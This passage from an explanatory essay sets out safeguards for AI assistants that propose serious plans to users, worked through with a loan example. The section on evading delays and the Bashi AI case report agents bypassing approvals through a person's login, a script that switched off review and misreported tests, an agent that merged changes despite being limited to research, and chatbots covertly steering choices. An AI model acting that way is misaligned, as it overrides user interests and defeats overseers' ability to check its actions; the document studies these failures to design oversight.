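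Harrison proposes that a purchase from an uninvited salesperson should take effect only if the customer contacts the company between 24 and 48 hours after signing. The seller could not contact the customer during that time. He doesn't give cancellation or opt-in rates, so his article is better evidence that people stick with what they have agreed than that opting in leads to better choices. To keep forgetful users from losing good plans, the executor can itself send one neutral reminder. A sensible time is the end of the period, since Consumer Affairs Victoria found that people who cancelled often did so just after signing or just before time ran out.

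Software can already do part of this. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that holds an AI agent's action until a person responds. If the person approves, the system checks the action again, because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime. If the operator has set a time limit, the system treats a lack of response within that time as a rejection. For Ana's loan, the executor would also need to refuse any approval that came too early.

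### Waiting periods elsewhere

Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, lists compulsory waits that various places impose for gun purchases, abortion, sterilisation and divorce. These laws are an uncertain guide to Ana's case. A wait for a gun could prevent harm by letting a violent mood pass, even if the buyer learns nothing new, but Ana may be calm and still misunderstand what the loan will cost her.

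In Grossmann's own experiment, members of the American public set rules for someone playing a risky game. The player could open up to 25 boxes worth $20 each, one of which would wipe out all the winnings. The rule-makers expected players to take less risk if they had a day to think. But those who could impose a wait didn't relax their limit on the number of boxes, so they seem to have treated the wait as additional protection. The experiment measured the rule-makers' beliefs and choices, and doesn't show whether a day's wait improves decisions.

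Experiments with AI advice have used much shorter delays. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who rated their trust in an AI system above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation. The wait reduced over-reliance and made their final answers more accurate. When trust was below 5, a ten-second "AI is thinking..." message before the recommendation did not help. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested a 30-second wait before the AI's suggestion, meant to give people time to form their own answer first, as in judge-first order.

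A pause can evidently make a trusting person look at advice more carefully. But ten seconds of attention to a question on a screen is very different from a week in which Ana goes to work and doesn't think about the loan. The effect of persuasion can fade over several months, but few people would accept a delay that long.

### Why time alone is not enough

A few quiet days can remove haste and excitement, but they can't correct a false belief or supply a missing option. If on Thursday Ana still judges the loan by its monthly payment, and still doesn't know that her existing lenders might give her eight years to pay, she will probably confirm it.

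Waiting can even make someone more committed to a bad decision. Sovern cites experiments in which people rated a horse's chances more highly once they had picked it to win. He also describes how people come to value things they feel they own. By Thursday, Ana may have planned how to spend the £780 she expects to save each month.

Consumer Affairs Victoria concludes that cooling-off periods suit mistakes that people recognise quickly, or cases where they can get useful information before the period ends. It cites a British parliamentary inquiry into timeshares, which found that even 14 days was probably too short for someone who had signed on holiday to get home, take legal advice and decide.

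The executor therefore has to make sure that three things happen while it holds the plan:

1. **The assistant stops persuading.** It doesn't raise the loan, send reminders or prepare more paperwork. If Ana asks about the loan, the executor gives her the documents and the reviewer's contact details. This is harder than keeping a salesman away, because she may use the assistant every day, so the deployer should check whether it brings up her debts in other conversations.
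2. **Ana gets a new source of information.** For a serious plan this is the second opinion. For a smaller one, a competing quote may be enough, as long as the assistant didn't choose it.
3. **The executor restates her original request.** It shows her first message and the main entries in the influence record, then asks an open question: "You asked how to lower your monthly costs. Which of these options would you like?" Asking "Do you still want the loan?" would put the assistant's plan back at the centre.

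### How long the delay should be

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes agents that act immediately, after a fixed time, after a time calculated from some measure, or when another party acknowledges the action. Reconfirmation requires this acknowledgement, but the executor still has to calculate the earliest and latest times for the acknowledgement.

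The earliest useful time is when the new information has arrived and Ana has had a night to think about it. The latest depends on what waiting costs. A delay of t days is worthwhile if

p × L > c × t

Here p is the chance that the delay, or something that happens during it, prevents a mistake. L is the loss that would remain after the user noticed the mistake and tried to reverse it, and c is the loss from each day of waiting. A plan that is easy to undo has a small L, so it justifies only a short delay or none.

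Suppose a debt adviser can see Ana in four days and her existing lenders will reply in seven. The executor allows one more night, asks her to confirm on day eight, and lets the plan lapse at the end of day ten if she hasn't confirmed. The new loan's interest rate is two percentage points below her current rate, so each day of waiting costs her about £3.29 in extra interest, or £33 over ten days. With £37,000 at stake, the delay is worthwhile if it has more than about a one-in-1,100 chance of preventing the wrong loan. This calculation excludes the adviser's fee. If a payment falls due during the ten days, Ana will also have to find £1,245 instead of £465. Most of the difference reduces her debt, but finding it could still be a problem if she is short of cash.

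By this calculation she could wait for months, but extra time adds little once the information has arrived, and people resent delays that seem pointless. In the 1970s, RESPA, an American law, made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving certain disclosures and completing a purchase. Sovern recounts that angry buyers surrounded a senator at a Green Bay Packers game and chanted "down with RESPA". Later rules required only one business day.

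Delay is harmful in urgent cases. Suppose a pipe bursts in Ana's house and the water causes £200 of damage an hour. The assistant proposes hiring an emergency plumber for £300, together with a £9,000 contract to replace all the pipes.

| | Secured loan | Emergency plumber | New pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the plan is a mistake | £37,000 | Perhaps £150, if the price is too high | Perhaps £4,000 |
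| Cost of waiting a day | About £3 | £4,800 | Very little, once the leak has stopped |
| Time needed for new information | Seven days | A few hours for another quote | A week for two more quotes |
| What the executor does | Holds it for eight days, then allows two for confirmation | Acts on Ana's first yes | Holds it until she has the quotes, then asks her to confirm |

The plan includes both calling a plumber and installing new pipes, but only calling the plumber is urgent. The executor should carry out the smallest step that prevents the harm and delay the rest.

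A right to cancel is the better rule when a plan is easy to reverse and the user will learn more by trying it. In Michel and Stenzel's model, customers who confirm an order must predict how much they will want the product, while those with a right to return it decide once they know. Ana could sensibly try a budgeting app this way, with a reminder before the free period ends. But she would learn very little about the later years of a 20-year loan by trying it for a week.

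### How an assistant can get round a delay

An assistant can split a plan into steps that each look too minor to delay. *WebGuard* (2025), which rates the risk of actions on websites, instructs its model to judge each action without considering how it might contribute to later steps. For example, it rates typing a review without submitting it as safe. *Magentic-UI* (2025) asks the user to approve actions that its developers have marked as always irreversible, and a language model decides which doubtful cases need approval.

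These are reasonable ways to check single actions. But an executor that used *WebGuard*'s rule to trigger a delay could let the assistant fill in Ana's whole application and delay only the final click. By then she may have paid for a valuation and told her family about the loan. The delay should therefore cover every step that commits her time or money to a serious plan. It should start only when the executor has the full terms, and restart if an important one changes. Otherwise the assistant could get her to agree to "look into borrowing", let eight days pass, and then fill in the details.

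An assistant can also claim that there is no time to wait. Consumer Affairs Victoria notes that traders may say an offer is open for only one day so that customers act before thinking it over. The executor should look for the deadline in a document from the lender, then compare the cost of missing it with the loss the delay might prevent. If the lender's rate will rise from 7% to 7.4% on Friday, missing the deadline would cost Ana about £3,500 over 20 years. Waiting would still be worthwhile if it had more than about a one-in-eleven chance of preventing a £37,000 mistake. The executor can also ask the lender to hold the rate.

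Waivers create a similar loophole. The 1970 proposal for American consumer law gave buyers three days to cancel, unless they had asked for goods or credit without delay in an emergency. An assistant could easily draft such a request for Ana to approve. In Victoria, some used-car dealers had customers sign away the cooling-off period in 30% to 40% of sales, and buyers often learned that they were signing a waiver only when they came to collect the car. For homes and building work, Victorian law allows a waiver only after the buyer has taken legal advice. Ana should likewise be able to waive the delay only after speaking to the reviewer through a channel the assistant can't use.

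The delay can become part of the sales pitch, because "nothing happens for eight days" makes it easier to say yes. Almost a third of the sellers who answered Sovern's question on this thought that buyers were more willing to buy because they could cancel. The executor can reduce this risk by first asking Ana only whether she wants someone to look into this particular loan, and waiting until the delay is over to ask her to agree to the loan.

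The executor needs a way to act quickly in real emergencies and a record of each time it does so. The deployer can review a sample of these cases and count how often each assistant calls a plan urgent. If an assistant calls a third of its serious plans urgent, the deployer should narrow the exception.

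## Combining the safeguards and testing them

A delay works only alongside the other safeguards, and they have to run in a particular order. For instance, the debt adviser gets a clean brief only if the executor stored Ana's first message before the assistant replied.

### Ana's loan, from first request to decision

The whole process could run like this:

1. **Day 0, before any advice.** The executor stores "How can I lower my monthly costs?" where the assistant can't edit it.
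2. **Day 0, triage.** The assistant drafts the secured loan and Ana says yes. Borrowing against a home is on the fixed list of serious decisions, so the executor holds the application whatever she said.
3. **Day 0, influence record.** Software reads the conversation log and records that the assistant raised the loan, added her home as security and never showed her the total repayment.
4. **Day 0, AI review.** A second model checks the application against original documents in fresh conversations. It finds that the form gives her income as £38,000, while her payslips show £35,000.
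5. **Day 0, a smaller question.** The executor asks Ana only whether she wants someone to look into this loan. She does.
6. **Day 4, human review.** A debt adviser writes down her own view from a clean brief before she sees the loan's terms. She would try cheaper insurance and the existing lenders first. She then meets Ana without the assistant.
7. **Day 7, missing facts.** The existing lenders offer to spread the debt over eight years, at £879 a month.
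8. **Day 8, decision.** The executor shows Ana her first message, the influence record and a table of her four options, then asks which she would like.
9. **Day 10, execution or lapse.** The executor carries out the exact terms she has chosen. If she has chosen nothing by the end of the day, the plan lapses.

If Ana takes the eight-year offer, the executor does not submit the assistant's application. If she still wants the 20-year loan, the executor submits the application with the correct income, unless the lender has changed any of the terms. It will not submit a form with the wrong income, even if she confirms it.

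| Fault in the plan | Step that should catch it | What would defeat that step |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant raised the loan and calls it Ana's idea | Stored request and log | The assistant can edit either of them |
| The form overstates her income | AI review | The reviewer takes the income from the assistant |
| Cheaper options are missing | The adviser's first written view | The brief already mentions a secured loan |
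| Only the monthly payment looks good | Table of options | The assistant chooses the columns |
| Ana agreed in haste | Eight-day hold | The assistant keeps urging her to borrow |
| The terms change after she agrees | Final comparison before submission | She approved "the loan" and no exact terms |

### How one summary or one login can defeat several checks

Suppose the executor saves time by letting the assistant summarise the case. The summary gives Ana's income as £38,000, describes her goal as the lowest possible payment and calls the loan "refinancing". The classifier may then fail to recognise a plan on the fixed list, and the AI reviewer has no reason to question the income. The debt adviser starts from the assistant's version of the goal, and the table on day eight repeats the summary's figures. The delay achieves little because every new opinion Ana hears is based on the same summary.

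Combined checks can miss many more bad plans when they all rely on the same flawed summary. Suppose three checks each miss 30% of bad plans, independently of one another. All three then miss 0.3³, or 2.7%, of bad plans. If they all use a summary that hides the fault in one bad plan out of five, they miss all of those plans and 2.7% of the rest, so about 22% of bad plans get through. Adding a fourth check that uses the same summary lowers this only to about 21%. Giving the original three checks the source documents brings the share of bad plans that get through back to 2.7%.

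A shared login can undermine independent review as much as a shared summary can. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes the team made, excluding routine updates by a software bot, were recorded as meeting the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI coding agent using Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, and no record shows which.

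The same account could also switch off the approval rule. An assistant that can read Ana's email and open her banking app could confirm the loan for her on day eight, so her confirmation has to come from a device or code that the assistant can't use.

### The end-to-end influence test

Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how much of the assistant's influence survives all of them. To measure that, a deployer can take two acceptable options, choose at random which one the assistant recommends, and look at what users finally do:

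influence = P(choose X | X recommended) − P(choose X | Y recommended)

Zero means that the recommendation made no difference to the average choice, and 100 points means that everyone followed it. Suppose some users have lenders who would spread a debt like Ana's over either seven years at £965 a month or eight years at £879. Neither option puts a home at risk, and the longer one costs about £3,300 more in total. If X is the seven-year option, the results might look like this:

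| | Chose X when the assistant recommended X | Chose X when it recommended Y | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 82% | 34% | 48 points |
| With safeguards | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

In this invented example, the safeguards remove three quarters of the influence. With 50 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 36-point fall in influence is about 26 points, so 200 users are enough to detect the fall but not to measure it precisely. The deployer should count the choice the executor carries out, because an earlier answer would not reflect the safeguards that come after it.

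Influence of this size is realistic. In the experiment with two index funds described at the start, 87% of people chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, compared with 34% when it promoted the worse one. What the chatbot promoted shifted choices by 53 percentage points, even though one fund was plainly better.

The deployer's test avoids that experiment's main danger because an independent reviewer approves both options for each user before the random draw. Whatever the result, the user gets a recommendation that suits them, even in the groups without safeguards. To keep this true, the assistant must give only accurate reasons, and the deployer should exclude anyone who has already expressed a preference. Users should also agree beforehand to take part.

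Companies already run experiments like this on live users. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix randomly changed the mix of titles it recommended to eight groups of about a million users each. Bad recommendations about debts can do more harm than bad film recommendations, so a test involving debts needs stricter rules about which options qualify.

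Asking users whether they felt steered doesn't work well, though it would be easier. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61% of people who used the promotional chatbot chose a sponsored book, but only 22% reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 41% still chose a sponsored book, about twice the share expected by chance, and 15% reported noticing bias.

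A high result can be harmless. If two options suit Ana equally well, it is sensible for her to save time by following the assistant's choice. But she might accept a bad option just as readily, and this test can't show whether she would.

The test also misses the assistant's influence over which options users see. If the assistant offered Ana only two secured loans, its recommendation might not affect her choice between them, but the assistant would already have led her to borrow against her home. The deployer can partly test for this by randomly leaving a third acceptable option out of some users' lists. If the later review reliably restores missing options, users should choose the third option about equally often whether or not it was on their original list.

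An assistant can also influence the result through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this on 40 shopping cases with simulated customers. After neutral questions, a language model picked the sponsored product in 16 cases, and it was the best choice in all 16. After questions designed to favour the sponsored product, the model picked it in 28 cases, and the 12 extra customers ended up worse off. In Ana's case, asking "How low does your payment need to be?" would favour the long loan before the assistant had recommended anything.

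### Testing with plans known to be bad

The influence test uses only acceptable options, so the deployer needs a second test to find out whether the process stops bad ones. The approval rate isn't enough to determine this. If a reviewer approves 38 of 40 plans and holds two bad ones, those may have been the only bad plans, or there may have been ten and she missed eight. A rising approval rate could mean either that the advisor has improved or that the reviewer has stopped reading.

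In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrules an AI system with how often that system is wrong. A reviewer who never overrules a system known to make mistakes isn't reviewing its plans. But checking whether she overrules the right ones requires knowing which plans are bad.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper on testing AI judgement in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then introducing one known error. A deployer could start with a sound plan for an invented user and make one change, such as altering the income, removing the cheapest option or lengthening the loan. If the reviewer objects, her reason should match the planted fault. The executor gives these plans a test mark that reviewers can't see and blocks them at the last step, before they reach a lender.

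The set should include plans with something missing, because omissions are the hardest faults to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where he had deleted information. The most important fault in Ana's plan is also an omission, since nothing in the application shows that cheaper insurance exists.

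The test also needs to include sound plans, so that it measures false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 47 planted faults in scientific software and 69 sound changes. Depending on the model, the reviewers caught 31 to 46 of the faults, but also rejected 0 to 40 of the sound changes. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell from his figures whether the best system was good at spotting faults or just objected often.

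Two measures from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise, separate these possibilities. Let H be the share of bad plans that a reviewer holds and F the share of good plans that she holds. Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity is how well she tells bad plans from good ones, and the threshold is how much evidence of a fault she needs before she objects.

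| Reviewer | Bad plans held | Good plans held | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| C | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

A and B are about equally good at spotting bad plans, but B waits for stronger evidence before objecting, so the deployer could ask it to object sooner. C catches as many bad plans as B, but objecting sooner would mostly produce false alarms, so C needs better information or training.

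In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures in an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. An AI recommendation didn't significantly change their overall accuracy, but people who saw one needed less evidence to say yes. Participants who knew more about the task distinguished the cases better, yet their thresholds shifted just as much. The task was far removed from debt advice, but a deployer that tracked only accuracy would have missed this shift.

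The test should cover the whole process as well as its parts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all AI agent activity and counting those that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. Suppose a deployer plants 50 bad plans and hires testers to play the users. Triage sends 45 to review, the reviewers object to 36, and the testers then drop 27. The reviewers caught 80% of the bad plans they saw, but 23 of the 50 would still have gone ahead. In nine of those 23 cases, the testers went ahead despite a correct objection, so the deployer should look at how it presents objections before it pays for better reviewers.

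*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of trial with a checklist, which an auditor can complete more cheaply. A checklist can confirm that Ana's reviewer exists and has authority to object, but not that she would notice the missing insurance.

### The workload

Suppose an organisation's assistant makes 1,000 proposals a month. Reviewing all of them at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, the work of three or four full-time staff. Reviewing the 40 that triage selects would take 20 hours. If the organisation spread the same 20 hours over all 1,000 proposals, each would get 72 seconds.

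A realistic budget is more than 20 hours. Ana's meeting alone takes several hours, and if ten of the 40 plans need three hours each, the total rises to 45. Checking a random 20 of the plans that passed triage adds ten hours, and ten test plans add five. The total of 60 hours is still less than an eighth of the time needed to review everything.

Reviewers' workload can grow quickly once people rely on AI agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set out to double its software output. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company kept pace by letting work bypass human reviewers, and automated review partly replaced them.

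The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed stable, which is evidence that replacing some human review did no obvious harm. However, people reverse only the mistakes they notice, and a bad loan, for example, might go unnoticed for years.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, a person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of code changes with no trace of AI use. For changes by people who ran whole fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%, or 40% among projects active throughout the period. These people's work had received less review even before agents arrived, when the rate was about 50%.

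Skipping review can be a deliberate way to prioritise. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that accept some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. An organisation that cannot review everything should decide openly what to skip. Ghanem recommends letting more low-risk actions run without approval, within limits that a named person sets, instead of giving each approval less attention.

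### Signs that people are working around the process

When review is slow, people and their assistants find ways to avoid it. Signs of avoidance can have innocent explanations, so they should prompt a closer look at the case before anyone is blamed.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several plans just below the threshold | They are unrelated | Whether they serve one goal or go to one supplier |
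| The same reasons in many reviews | The reviewer uses a template | Whether each review mentions a fact specific to that case |
| Reviews finished in seconds | The reviewer has seen the plan before and nothing has changed | When she opened the documents |
| Checks switched off | An emergency or maintenance | What the executor carried out while they were off |
| Approvals sent by an assistant | It passed on a person's decision | Whether the person confirmed the decision separately |

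Manji found several of these in his own company's records. A script once set the number of required approvals to zero, let one change through and restored the rule ten seconds later. Another script recorded four changes as having passed their tests when they hadn't, because it read a general status instead of the result of the required test. An agent also merged seven changes in 58 seconds, before the tests on six of them had started. The rules allowed these merges because the changes went into a working area and the combined result still had to pass review before it reached the main code.

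Written instructions did little to prevent such behaviour. Manji's team told one agent to do only research and reporting, but it merged two changes anyway. Of 45 standing written corrections the team gave its agents, 35 had no technical barrier to enforce them.

An engineer also approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. The system recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went ahead without the fix. If Ana's adviser writes "fine, as long as the term is ten years", the executor should treat this as an objection until the term is ten years.

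Some reviews are thorough only for certain outcomes. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), gives an example from recruitment. A manager may weigh up a successful candidate's answers, yet reject another with one click because of a low automated score. Reviewers of AI plans may similarly study the plans they put on hold and approve the rest with one click. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

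### A light version and a full version

Ana can use most of the safeguards without special software, though less reliably.

| Safeguard | One person | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Write down the question before opening the chat | Store it where the assistant can't edit it |
| Separate executor | Let the assistant draft, but submit forms and payments yourself | Give advisor and executor separate accounts and permissions |
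| Triage | Keep a short list of decisions that always need outside advice | Use a fixed list, a separate classifier and random checks |
| Second opinion | Ask someone qualified for their view before describing the plan | Keep a panel of tested reviewers and send them clean briefs |
| Disclosure | Note who first suggested the plan and what else you considered | Build the influence record from the log |
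| Delay | Wait for one new fact or quote, then decide again | Hold serious plans until the user reconfirms |

The light version might take Ana a few hours a year, and she would also pay any adviser's fee. She can't run a randomised test on herself, but she can open a new conversation and ask the assistant to argue for a different option. If she finds that argument just as convincing, she should base her decision on the documents and the adviser's view.

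An organisation should begin with the log, separate accounts and the fixed list, because the later safeguards depend on them. It then needs one person who is responsible for the process and gains nothing from approvals. Each month that person should check the influence score, the shares of bad and good test plans that reviewers held, the hours spent and the signs of evasion. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds the useful question of whether reviewers could change the outcome.

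Reviewers also need regular practice without AI help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it, and recommends rotating staff and training them to recognise fatigue. The monthly test plans can show whether reviewers are losing these skills. The organisation should set a minimum catch rate in advance. If reviewers fall below it, the executor should stop carrying out serious plans until the reviewers improve or are replaced.
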